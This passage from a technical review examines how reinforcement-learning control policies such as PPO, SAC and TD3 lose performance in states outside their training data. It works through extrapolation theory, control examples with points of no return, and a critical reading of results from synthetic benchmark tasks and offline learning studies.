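|---|---|---|
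| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 4.4 | 22% |
| 40 | 16.3 | 41% |
| 80 | 44.7 | 56% |

The overshoot is always smaller than the starting distance, so the mass still settles at the target after swinging back and forth. From 40 units, the ideal controller reaches the target in 5.7 seconds. The controller with the straight line is still 2.6 units away after 10.6 seconds, at the end of its second swing. The agent gets gradually worse at the job but doesn't fail.

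The trained networks behaved this way. With a steep line, the mass braked too late from 20 and 40 units and overshot noticeably. With a flatter line, it did well from 40 units but crept towards the target from 10 and 20. Performance can therefore fall when the mass starts either closer to the target or farther from it than the distance that suits the agent. The steep line belonged to a DDPG network and the flatter one to a PPO network, but Zhang and colleagues found that lines flatten as the starting distance grows. Someone comparing only those two networks could easily mistake an effect of starting distance for an effect of the algorithm.

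Saturation can also cause complete failure. In one unsuccessful network, the straight lines divided the plane into sectors. In some sectors, the position, velocity and acceleration all had the same sign, so a mass there accelerates away from the target. Because the sector widens with distance, the mass never leaves it. Zhang and colleagues call these sectors dead zones.

### How ReLU networks extrapolate

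Schulman and colleagues used tanh units for PPO, while Fujimoto and colleagues used ReLU units for TD3. A ReLU unit returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others, so it never saturates on the positive side. Zhang and colleagues also tried networks with ReLU units and bias terms on the double integrator. They again found straight boundaries, but could no longer tell from the weights where the boundaries would lie.

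A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and since it has a finite number of them, it must eventually become linear in any direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens quickly. Take a point $x_0 = t v$ at distance $t$ from the origin in direction $v$. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a distance $t$ proportional to $1/\epsilon$ at which

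$$\left|\frac{f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon,$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with two layers that learns by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the data almost perfectly, with $R^2$ always above 0.99.

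Linear extrapolation is correct if the target is linear. Even then, Xu and colleagues could guarantee success only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or when some inputs kept the same sign. A walker that has learned to run produces mostly same-sign data, because its forward speed is nearly always positive.

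*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) compared networks with several types of unit, trained to fit $x^2$ on data between −3 and 3. Past $x = 3$, a ReLU network continues with a slope of about 6, so at $x = 6$ it predicts about 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate like tanh units, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat on one side, but a trained network contains units facing both ways and therefore grows in both directions. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$, the GELU network gave about 1,100 and 1,200, where the true value is 40,000.

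Rocha and colleagues distinguish between what a network can represent and what it can learn from its data. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but if it sees only three of them in training, it will not reproduce the other 47. Likewise, a policy will not learn a change in behaviour that is needed only outside its training data, such as switching from correcting a lean to taking a step.

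Linear growth has a limited effect on actions, because implementations of PPO, SAC and TD3 normally keep them within the permitted range. Far enough from the training data, each torque tends to stay at its maximum or minimum, whatever the situation requires. Value estimates have no such limit and can keep rising as states move further from the data. This makes the overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues warn about more likely in unfamiliar states.

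Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer to a standard mean and spread, prevents a network's output from growing without limit as inputs move away from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks a single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set, whereas without normalisation it grows without bound for some training sets. Small networks behaved as predicted when Ziomek and colleagues trained them on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The ordinary network continued the trend at the edge of its data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off. A bounded output can still be wrong, as it was on the straight line, where continuing the trend is correct.

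Some networks' predictions drift towards a constant, rather than extrapolating linearly, as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this pattern in a study of eight datasets of images and text. The constant was close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. They traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the fixed bias terms dominated the output.

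Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. Outputs grow linearly in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and drift towards a constant in networks with high-dimensional inputs. A small network that takes the walker's 17 numbers as input is closer to the first type, and a policy that takes camera images is closer to the second. A constant output would be little use to a walker, since the average torque over a stride is wrong for most moments of the stride. These studies all trained networks on fixed targets. In reinforcement learning the targets change as the agent learns, so the theorems of Xu and colleagues and Ziomek and colleagues do not strictly apply.

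### What training leaves undetermined

The shape of the network still leaves many policies possible outside the data. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, asked which of them gradient descent selects. They studied a linear system with state $x_h$ and control $u_h$,

$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1},$$

and a linear controller $u_h = K x_h$. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over $H$ steps, and control is free. The matrix $B$ is invertible, so the controller can push the state in every direction. The best action is therefore to cancel the state in a single step, which requires $(A+BK)x = 0$.

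Training uses too few starting states to span the state space. The training cost depends only on how the controller $K$ acts within the span of those states, so $K$ can do anything in the perpendicular directions without affecting it. Infinitely many controllers are therefore perfect in training, and outside that span they range from perfect to useless.

Razin and colleagues start training the controller from $K = 0$. Each gradient step adds to $K$ a matrix whose rows are linear combinations of the states visited so far. The controller's action therefore remains exactly zero for any state perpendicular to every state visited in training.

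For example, suppose the state has two coordinates, episodes last two steps, $B$ is the identity matrix and training always starts from (1, 0). If the uncontrolled system leaves the state where it is, training never visits (0, 1), and the trained controller does nothing there. If the uncontrolled system instead swaps the two coordinates at every step, the first training episode goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back. A single gradient step of size ¼ then produces a controller that moves the state from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and from (0, 1) to (½, 0) instead of (1, 0).

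Learning stops at this point because the training cost is as low as possible. The state (0, 1) no longer occurs in training, since the controller now cancels (1, 0) immediately. The agent learned about (0, 1) only because its first controller was bad enough to let the system reach it.

Razin and colleagues extended the swapping system to $D$ coordinates, which the system shifts round in a cycle. They measured the squared length of the next state, averaged over the untrained directions, and divided it by the result for a controller that is perfect in training but does nothing in those directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation. When $H$ is a multiple of $D$, the ratio is at most

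$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

With five coordinates, this bound is 0.64 for episodes of 5 steps and 0.10 for episodes of 20. Longer episodes visit the untrained directions more often. In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. In this control problem, the smallest-weight solution does nothing in the untrained directions, so policy gradient found a different and better one.

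The third theorem covers systems with a random matrix $A$ and is much weaker. It shows that the first gradient step improves extrapolation on average, but only if the step is tiny. With five coordinates and episodes of five steps, the largest gradient step it permits guarantees an average improvement of only about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. The experiments are better evidence for random systems. Over 20 runs of each system type at this size, controllers extrapolated substantially but imperfectly in the cyclic and random systems, and not at all when the system left the state in place. Extending the episodes to eight steps helped, but much longer episodes made training unreliable.

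### Pendulum and quadcopter experiments

Razin and colleagues then trained ReLU networks to control two non-linear systems. One was a pendulum that the network had to bring upright and hold there. Training used two starting angles, each 0.5 radians from upright. In tests from five other angles, including hanging straight down, the network always brought the pendulum to within 0.04 radians of upright.

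For comparison, Razin and colleagues trained a second network to do well from the two training angles and badly from the others. It also held the pendulum upright from the training angles, but it left the pendulum hanging down when started from any of the five test angles. Training performance therefore could not be used to tell which controller would extrapolate. Ordinary training did produce a controller that extrapolates, and they suggest this is because the pendulum falls during early training and so passes through the lower angles. The simulation also put no limit on the torque, so the controller could lift the pendulum from any angle.

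The quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, gave more mixed results. It had to hover at a height of 1 metre, and training started it at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres. When tested from 0.5 and 0.25 metres, the policy did worse from the start farther outside the training range. At the end of the one-second episode, the drone was falling faster than 1 metre per second in one of the five runs from 0.5 metres and in all five runs from 0.25 metres. The test covered only two starting heights and one trained network, but it used an actual neural network to control an unstable system.

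The explanation fits a further test less well. After training from starts up to 0.5 metres to the side of the target, the drone came within 0.2 metres of the target position from starts as far as 1.25 metres to the side, although it was still moving at 0.9 to 3.6 metres per second. A falling drone doesn't drift sideways by itself, so early training should not have visited those positions. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration. Possibly, the drone also got close because the same tilt corrects a sideways error wherever it occurs, so a network that has learned to correct an error of 0.5 metres may need little new behaviour to correct one of 1.25 metres.

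### The performance difference lemma

The return depends on the agent's mistakes at every step, and the performance difference lemma gives the exact relation. It goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that start from the same state $s_0$,

$$V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{s_0},\,a\sim\pi}\left[V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,a)\right].$$

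Here $V$ is the expected discounted return from a state, and $d^{\pi}_{s_0}$ is the discounted distribution of states the agent visits starting from $s_0$. The difference in brackets is the return lost if the agent chooses one action in state $s$ and the optimal policy chooses all later ones.

The proof replaces the optimal policy's actions with the agent's one at a time. If the agent chooses only the first action, the loss is the bracketed term in the starting state. If it also chooses the second, this adds the bracketed term in the next state, multiplied by $\gamma$. The note *Performance Difference Lemma* repeats this step indefinitely to obtain the formula. It also gives a version for episodes of fixed length, in which the losses are summed without discounting.

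With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is 100. A walker that earns 5 points per step has a discounted return of about 500, so mistakes that lose an average of 0.05 points per step reduce it by 5 points, or 1 per cent. Mistakes lower the return only in states the agent visits. An unfamiliar start changes the distribution of visited states, $d^{\pi}_{s_0}$, so the return can fall sharply even though the policy is the same.

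The lemma holds for any policy, however the agent learned it, and any other policy can replace the optimal one as the reference. It doesn't predict how performance falls with distance from the training distribution, because $d^{\pi}_{s_0}$ is unknown until the agent has run from the new start. Nor does it relate the loss in return to the size of the action error. In an unstable system, the same action error can cause almost no loss in one state and a total loss in another.

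### A system with a point of no return

Consider a system with a single number as its state,

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1,$$

in which the agent must bring $x$ to zero. Without control, $x$ grows by 20 per cent per step. The strongest possible braking changes $x$ to $1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x < 5$. No policy can recover from beyond 5. The states between 0 and 5 are controllable, meaning that at least one policy can still succeed from them.

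Now suppose an agent chooses the right action when little braking is needed but never brakes harder than 0.6, perhaps because its network saturates there. At that limit, the state changes from $x$ to $1.2x - 0.6$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x < 3$. The table compares this agent with one that uses the full braking range. The weaker agent has failed once $x$ passes 5.

| Start | Braking up to 1 | Braking up to 0.6 |
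|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Reaches zero in 3 steps | Reaches zero in 7 steps |
| 2.9 | Reaches zero in 5 steps | Reaches zero in 19 steps |
| 3.1 | Reaches zero in 6 steps | Fails after 17 steps |
| 4.0 | Reaches zero in 9 steps | Fails after 4 steps |
| 4.9 | Reaches zero in 22 steps | Fails after 1 step |
| 5.1 | Cannot recover | Cannot recover |

The action error is 0.4 at both 2.9 and 3.1, which is 20 per cent of the range from −1 to 1. At 2.9 this error slows the agent down but it still always succeeds, while at 3.1 it always fails. Measuring action error alone therefore cannot show how much return an agent loses.

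The length of the test matters too. After 10 steps, the weaker agent that started from 3.1 is at 3.6, and an observer might still think it will recover.

If $x$ shrinks by itself, the same error has only a limited effect. In the system $x' = 0.8x + u$, a constant action error of 0.4 shifts the state by at most $0.4/(1-0.8) = 2$, and the system can recover from any starting state. How an agent's performance degrades therefore depends on the system's stability as well as on the policy. Two studies of equally good networks could find gradual decline in one system and sudden failure in another.

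Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when an agent learns only from recordings of an expert, its error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen with any learning method if the system may be unstable. If the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, it can happen even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

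The proof for stable systems uses two systems that could have produced the same recordings. Each has its own expert, whose policy would destabilise the other system. An agent that imitates the recordings closely will destabilise at least one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

These results also cover offline reinforcement learning from expert data, but not PPO, SAC or TD3 in their usual form, because those algorithms act on the system during training, so an agent that destabilises the system sees the result and can correct it. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple imitation works well if the expert stabilises the system and its data are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this work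 with two remedies, collecting exploratory data and predicting several actions at once. An agent that learns by trial and error gets some spread from its own exploration, but is protected only as far as it explores.

### Policies that return to random actions

If a network's behaviour away from its training data is arbitrary, designers can choose that behaviour in advance. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that, in unfamiliar states, returns to an approximately uniform distribution over actions. The policy's architecture, HetStat, comes from a 2023 study by Watson and colleagues.

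The policy computes features $\varphi(s)$ of the state and combines them with random weights that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The action is $\tanh(z)$, where

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu^{\top}\varphi(s),\ \varphi(s)^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi(s)\right).$$

The features are stationary, meaning the product $\varphi(s)^{\top}\varphi(s')$ depends only on the distance between the two states. Far from the data, the mean of $z$ returns to zero and its spread returns to the fixed value it had before training. Exact stationarity would need infinitely many features, so Palenicek and colleagues approximate it with a finite set of random periodic functions. They apply these functions to the output of an ordinary network, so distance from the data is measured in that network's learned features, which can hide differences between states.

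HetStat is intended to improve further learning after imitation. The agent first imitates demonstrations of robot manipulation, usually 200 per task, and then continues with reinforcement learning under a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. With an ordinary network, this penalty would tie the agent to arbitrary actions in states that the demonstrations do not cover, whereas with HetStat it encourages exploration there. Replacing HetStat with an ordinary network clearly made learning less stable in 6 of 11 tasks. Part of the benefit may come from easier gradient descent, because HetStat also made the optimisation problem about 100 times better conditioned on the one task where this was analysed. The experiments did not measure how performance changes with distance from the data.

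An agent that has finished training and has to recover from a push may do worse with random actions than with imperfect ones. In the system $x' = 1.2x + u$, uniform random actions average zero, so an agent starting at $x = 4$ is at 5.76 on average after two steps, too far out for any action to bring it back. The agent that brakes at only 0.6 is at 4.44 after the same two steps. Random actions are useful when an agent can fail, start again and learn from the attempt.

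### Which assumptions fail for walking robots

The performance difference lemma applies unchanged to a walking robot, whether PPO, SAC or TD3 trained the policy. So does the principle that some states are beyond recovery, which follows from the robot's physics and motor limits. Tanh saturation doesn't depend on the algorithm either, but it describes behaviour far from the training states. The episode ends before the walker can tilt very far, but its joint velocities can move much farther from their usual values, so they are more likely to saturate the network. Zhang and colleagues leave non-linear or higher-dimensional systems to future work.

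Part of the analysis by Razin and colleagues applies beyond the method they studied. If a linear policy starts at zero, plain gradient updates computed from visited states can change it only in the directions spanned by those states. This would also hold for SAC and TD3. The bound for the cyclic system, however, assumes exact gradients from a known model of the system, whereas PPO estimates gradients from samples.

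The walker most clearly violates the assumption of full control. Razin and colleagues assume as many independent controls as state variables, so a good controller can correct any deviation in one step. The walker has 6 torques for 17 state variables. It cannot correct a lean immediately, and while both feet are off the ground, no torque can change the path of its centre of mass. Its controller has to plan a recovery over many steps, during which errors can grow.

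The assumption that control carries no penalty also fails, because the walker's reward includes a small penalty for large torques. This probably matters less, because although a control penalty can leave only one optimal controller in the linear problem, a neural network has so many weights that its training states will hardly determine its behaviour everywhere.

Bad early controllers also help the agent explore here to some extent, because an untrained walker's falls include leaning states that a good gait never visits. But the episode ends soon after the fall begins, so the data contain few examples of a successful recovery. A neural network may also lose what it learned from these falls during later updates. In the linear example with two coordinates, the controller kept what it had learned from early exploration because learning stopped as soon as it was perfect in training.

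Finally, the linear and double-integrator models leave out contact with the ground. A walker leaning forward by 0.3 radians may be able to catch itself if one leg is free to swing ahead, but it may already be certain to fall if the swinging foot is caught behind the other leg. These two states can be equally far from the training data.

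## Tests against a known optimal policy

When a walker falls from an unusual pose, a tester usually cannot tell whether a better policy would have kept it upright. Pleiss and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial tasks called Synthetic Monitoring Environments, for which they choose the optimal policy first and build the reward around it. The tester then knows the correct action in every state, inside or outside the training box. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and the paper is on the programme of the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August.

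### How the artificial tasks work

In the default task, a state has eight numbers and an action has four, all between 0 and 1. The next state is

$$s' = \psi(s + aW + b), \qquad \psi(x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\cos 2\pi x),$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix of random positive weights, $b$ is a fixed random offset and $\psi$ is the zigzag function that folds every result back into the box. Each row of $W$ adds up to 1, so every action has the same total influence, spread over the state's coordinates. If a coordinate is 0.4 and the action and offset together add 0.5, the sum of 0.9 folds back to 0.2.

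Pleiss and colleagues considered two simpler ways to keep states in the box, but each has a problem that the zigzag avoids. A sigmoid function saturates, so states could collapse into a small part of the box, and an agent could then do well by learning only that part. Keeping only the digits after the decimal point would make a coordinate jump from 1 to 0.

The optimal policy is a neural network with fixed random weights. Each layer computes

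$$y = \Phi\left(\sqrt{12}\,Q\,(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\right),$$

where the rows of $Q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the factor $\sqrt{12}$ gives each weighted sum a variance of 1. A sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, and $\Phi$ turns a standard normal variable into a uniform one. The optimal actions therefore cover the range from 0 to 1 almost evenly. If they clustered around one value, an agent could score well by choosing that value everywhere.

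A network with one layer gives a nearly linear policy. Each additional layer makes the relation between state and action more complex, so the number of layers controls how hard the policy is to learn.

The reward depends on how close the agent's action $a$ is to the optimal action $a^*$. With $N_a$ numbers per action, the action score $\tilde r$ and the reward $\hat r$ are

$$\tilde r = 1 - \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i |a_i - a_i^*|, \qquad \hat r = \max\left(0,\ 4(\tilde r - 0.75)\right).$$

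For example, suppose the optimal action is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7) and the agent chooses (0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8). The average gap is 0.1, so the action score is 0.9 and the reward is 0.6.

The cut-off is 0.75 because an agent that always chooses 0.5 has an average gap of 0.25. Such an agent would earn somewhat more than the return of 0 that Pleiss and colleagues state, because steps scoring below 0.75 count as zero and don't offset those scoring above it. With four independent uniform actions, the reward averages 0.117 per step, or about 12 of the 100 points available in an episode.

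Users can make the reward less informative by having the environment deliver the accumulated reward only every $k$ steps, withhold rewards below a threshold, or end the episode when a step's reward is too low. When rewards are delayed, the agent also observes how much of the episode has passed and how much reward it has accumulated.

In the default task, the optimal policy earns 1 point per step from any state. A poor action therefore costs only the reward lost at that step. In the terms of the performance difference lemma,

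$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) = 1 - \hat r.$$

The agent can recover from any state in these tasks, so a low score always reflects a poor action. But the tasks omit much of what makes real control difficult. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks do not simulate severe bottlenecks or discontinuous dynamics, such as a foot striking the ground.

### Experiments with PPO, SAC and TD3

Pleiss and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on 100-step episodes, using the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library and 10 random seeds. Starting from the default task, they varied six properties one at a time: the number of state coordinates, the number of action coordinates, the delay of the reward, the minimum reward, the number of layers in the optimal policy, and the threshold for ending an episode early. They present the experiments mainly as a check that the tasks behave sensibly, and say they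 were not looking for new findings about the algorithms.

In evaluations inside the box during training, TD3 did very well in simple tasks but deteriorated fastest as the number of dimensions grew. SAC performed best with large state and action spaces. PPO handled long reward delays better than the other two, but its performance dropped more when the environment withheld small rewards.

After training, Pleiss and colleagues compared the agent's action with the optimal one in 50,000 states from the training box and the five shells around it. They used the action score instead of the reward because the reward is zero for every action below the cut-off, and so does not distinguish a poor action from a terrible one. Averaged over all experiments, performance was 1.38 per cent lower in the nearest shell than in the box (standard deviation 1.90) and 5.10 per cent lower in the outermost shell (standard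 deviation 4.70).

The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the drop varied widely between experiments, and some agents may have scored slightly higher outside the box than inside.

In the text, Pleiss and colleagues give only these overall averages, which don't show whether PPO, SAC or TD3 decays fastest. An appendix chart shows the algorithms separately. Their software package, *SME-RL*, returns the agent's action and the optimal action for every test state, so a researcher could rerun the experiments and calculate exact figures for each algorithm. By default, however, the package draws test states only from inside the box.

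The paper also leaves open whether the 5.10 per cent drop is a share of the score in the box or a difference in percentage points. An agent that scores 0.95 in the box would score 0.902 in the outermost shell in the first case and 0.899 in the second. The distinction hardly matters here, but it matters more for success rates, which can be much lower. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a study of a two-armed space robot, SAC's success rate fell from 78.6 to 68.6 per cent on targets outside the training region, and PPO's fell from 7.4 to 2.6 per cent. SAC lost more in percentage points (10.0 against 4.8), while PPO lost more in relative terms (65 per cent against 13).

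### How large a five per cent drop is

A small drop in action score can mean a large loss of reward because the useful part of the scale begins at about 0.75. If an agent's score falls by about 5 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.90, its average action error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Its reward falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, provided few individual steps score below that cut-off.

The 0.75 baseline applies only inside the box. Farther out, the weighted sums in the optimal policy become larger, and $\Phi$ pushes more of the optimal actions close to 0 or 1. An agent that always chooses 0.5 is then farther from the optimal action on average. If the weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score of this constant agent is

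$$1 - \frac{\arctan \sigma}{\pi}.$$

In the box, $\sigma$ is 1, which gives 0.75. For a single-layer policy with eight state coordinates and test states drawn evenly from each shell, $\sigma$ rises to about 2.1 in the outermost shell. The approximate results follow.

| Region | Score of an agent that always chooses 0.5 | Optimal actions within 0.05 of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training box | 0.75 | 10% |
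| 0 to 20% expansion | 0.71 | 19% |
| 20 to 40% | 0.69 | 26% |
| 40 to 60% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 60 to 80% | 0.65 | 39% |
| 80 to 100% | 0.64 | 44% |

The constant agent's score drops by about 0.11 from the box to the outermost shell, roughly twice the average drop for the trained agents. So the trained agents probably follow the optimal policy some distance beyond the box. The comparison is rough, because the reported average also includes tasks with other numbers of dimensions and layers. The constant agent would score about 0.70 in the outermost shell with two layers and nearly 0.75 again with ten, because each added layer spreads the actions more evenly.

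The moving baseline changes how serious a given drop looks. In the box, an agent that scores 0.95 has closed 80 per cent of the gap between the constant agent and a perfect one. If it scores 0.90 in the outermost shell of the single-layer task, it has closed 72 per cent of the gap there. By this measure it has lost a tenth of its skill, although its reward has fallen by a quarter. Reward is the right measure of what the agent loses by being in that shell, but the share of the gap closed better shows how well its policy extrapolates.

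### Clipped actions and the shape of the target

When the optimal action is close to a limit, the agent only has to get the direction right. If its network's output keeps growing in that direction with distance from the box, clipping sets the action to the limit, however inaccurate the output was. Pleiss and colleagues warn that scores far from the box need careful interpretation for agents that clip their actions, particularly before training has converged. PPO implementations usually clip actions.

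SAC and TD3 may have an advantage of their own in the single-layer task, because the tanh function that bounds their actions has almost the same shape as $\Phi$. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1,

$$\left|\Phi(z) - \frac{1+\tanh(0.851\,z)}{2}\right| < 0.01$$

for every $z$. In the single-layer task, $z$ is a linear function of the state. A network that learned this function and continued it in a straight line outside its data would therefore be nearly perfect at any distance. ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in this way. A straight line with clipping fits less well, with a largest error of about 0.05 at best, though PPO's network can also learn to bend the line inside the box.

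The default networks also differ. In Stable-Baselines3, PPO uses two layers of 64 tanh units, SAC two layers of 256 ReLU units, and TD3 two ReLU layers with 400 and 300 units. If SAC decayed more slowly than PPO in these tasks, the cause could be the learning rule, network size, unit type, or the resemblance between SAC's output function and the optimal policy. Training all three algorithms with the same hidden layers would rule out network size and unit type. Replacing $\Phi$ in the optimal policy with a function of a different shape would test whether the resemblance matters.

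Pleiss and colleagues define the optimal actions outside the box by applying the same network to the larger numbers. This definition is reasonable, but nothing in the agent's training data requires it.

The zigzag function in the transition rule repeats with period 1, so coordinates of 0.3 and 1.3 lead to exactly the same next state if the agent takes the same action. A designer could therefore equally make the optimal action repeat too. An agent with an ordinary network would very probably fail a test based on that policy, because its output doesn't repeat.

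Pleiss and colleagues considered basing the optimal policy on the zigzag function but rejected it because neural networks learn slowly varying functions more readily than rapidly oscillating ones, so the task would have become extremely hard as its complexity increased. They chose a smoother target that networks can learn. The average drop of 5.10 per cent is therefore evidence about targets that continue smoothly beyond the training data, and it provides little evidence about tasks that need a new kind of action there.

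### Why errors do not accumulate

The tests compare one action at a time and never continue an episode from a state outside the box. If they did, the agent's next state would be back inside the box, whatever action it chose. In an episode worth up to 100 points, an agent that started in the outermost shell would earn on average about 0.2 points less on the first step than it would inside the box.

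Other deviations are equally harmless in the default task. The zigzag has a slope of 2, so two states a millionth apart can be far apart after 20 steps even if the agent takes the same actions from both. This divergence doesn't change the best obtainable return, because all states are equally good.

In walking robots, by contrast, errors can grow until recovery is impossible, so a curve of action error against distance from the training distribution cannot be converted into a curve of return without a model of the system. The double integrator studied by Zhang and colleagues is a useful intermediate case because its optimal controller is known and its errors still have lasting effects.

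### Whether the training states fill the box

As noted earlier, the proof that states stay evenly spread over the box does not cover a policy that reacts to the state. How uneven the spread can become is easiest to see with one state coordinate and one action. The single weight in $W$ must then be 1. Suppose the weight in the optimal policy is negative, so that

$$a^* = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{12}\,(s - \tfrac{1}{2})\right).$$

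The optimal policy assigns high actions to low states and low actions to high states, which keeps the sum $s + a^*$ between 0.943 and 1.057. The fold at most doubles the width of this interval, so all next states lie in a region that covers less than a quarter of the box. An agent that follows the optimal policy spends 99 of its 100 steps in that region, and only its random starting states cover the rest of the box.

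States can bunch together much less in the default task, because each of the four actions is spread over eight coordinates and moves any one of them by only about an eighth of the action's value. Bunching is a greater risk in the versions with few dimensions. If the data leave part of the box nearly empty, an agent may already make larger errors inside the box, and the measured drop at the box's edge will understate the effect of distance from the data. A tester can check for this by plotting the states that the trained agent visits.

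### The association between score and drop

Pleiss and colleagues report a positive association of 0.66 between an agent's score in the training box and how much that score drops in the outermost shell. They write the figure as the "cos" of the two quantities, so it could be a correlation or a cosine similarity, which need different interpretations.

Suppose first that it is a correlation. The score in the box, $X$, enters both quantities, since the drop is $X - Y$, where $Y$ is the score in the outermost shell. This produces a correlation by itself. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, then

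$$\mathrm{corr}(X,\,X-Y) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If the two scores are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the result is 0.71. The agents with high scores in the box would then show the largest drops merely because they started with high scores, so a value of 0.66 would not be evidence that good agents are fragile.

But unrelated scores are not a realistic baseline, because an agent that has learned the task well should also tend to do well just outside the box. With $\rho = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.22, and 0.66 would be well above that.

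A fairer test is to correlate the drop with the average of the two scores. This correlation is positive only when scores vary more in the box than in the outermost shell. If the reported drops are in percentage points, then given the figures of 0.66 and 4.70, the correlation is positive whenever the standard deviation of the box scores exceeds about 3.6 points. Pleiss and colleagues don't report that standard deviation, but it is probably larger than 3.6 points because their tasks range from easy to very hard. Some real association is therefore plausible.

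Even so, the association may come from differences between tasks. When the optimal policy has many layers, an agent may learn little more than to choose values near 0.5. Such an agent scores low in the box and loses little outside it, because the constant action scores about the same in both places. These tasks can be hard to learn. In an experiment with recorded data in the same paper, networks trained to imitate 50,000 examples of optimal behaviour scored 0.998 when the optimal policy had one layer and 0.803 when it had 50. Comparing agents trained on the same task would show whether the better ones lose more outside the box.

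If the figure of 0.66 is a cosine similarity, it gives no support for the claim. Cosine similarity does not subtract the averages, so two lists of mostly positive numbers nearly always have a high value. If every agent had the same score in the box, there could be no association at all, yet the reported mean and standard deviation of the drop would give

$$\frac{5.10}{\sqrt{5.10^2 + 4.70^2}} = 0.74.$$

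The reported value is lower than this.

### Action error against an expert

A known optimal policy can also show whether an agent that learns from a fixed dataset has improved on its data. Pleiss and colleagues recorded data in which they mixed each optimal action with the action of an unrelated random policy. At the highest noise level in the single-layer task, the recorded behaviour had an action score of 0.836. Imitation reached 0.840, about the same as the data. Implicit Q-Learning, an offline algorithm that also uses the recorded rewards, reached 0.912. With 50 layers, both methods scored below their noisy data.

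For simulated robots with no known optimal policy, researchers can use a skilled agent as the reference. Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, did this for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared their method, which produces an action in a single step, with Diffusion Q-Learning, which does so by gradually removing noise over several steps. Both methods learned from recordings of agents well below expert level. The "medium" dataset came from a moderately good agent, and the "medium-replay" dataset came from the replay buffer of an agent in training.

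Nguyen and Yoo then took the states from a separate recording of an expert and measured the mean squared difference between each policy's action and the expert's. They describe these states as largely outside the training distribution. The table also gives each policy's score when it controlled the robot, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Training data | Method | Squared action error on the expert's states | Score in the task |
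|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One-step | 0.458 | 63.8 |
| Medium | Diffusion | 0.462 | 51.1 |
| Medium-replay | One-step | 0.560 | 51.2 |
| Medium-replay | Diffusion | 0.582 | 47.8 |

Nguyen and Yoo conclude that their method generalises better to unfamiliar states. The two policies' action errors differ by only about 1 per cent on the first dataset and 4 per cent on the second, and the paper doesn't report how much these errors vary between training runs. It also doesn't report the errors on training states, so the figures don't measure how much either policy deteriorates in unfamiliar ones. Both policies learned from behaviour worse than the expert's, so they may differ from the expert by nearly as much in familiar states.

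The size of the errors is also hard to judge. A squared error of 0.458 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.68 per action, about a third of the range from −1 to 1. An agent that applied no torque would have a squared error of 0.33 if the expert's torques were spread evenly over the range, and 1 if they were always at the limits. Without the actual error for such an agent, we can't tell whether 0.458 is better or worse than applying no torque.

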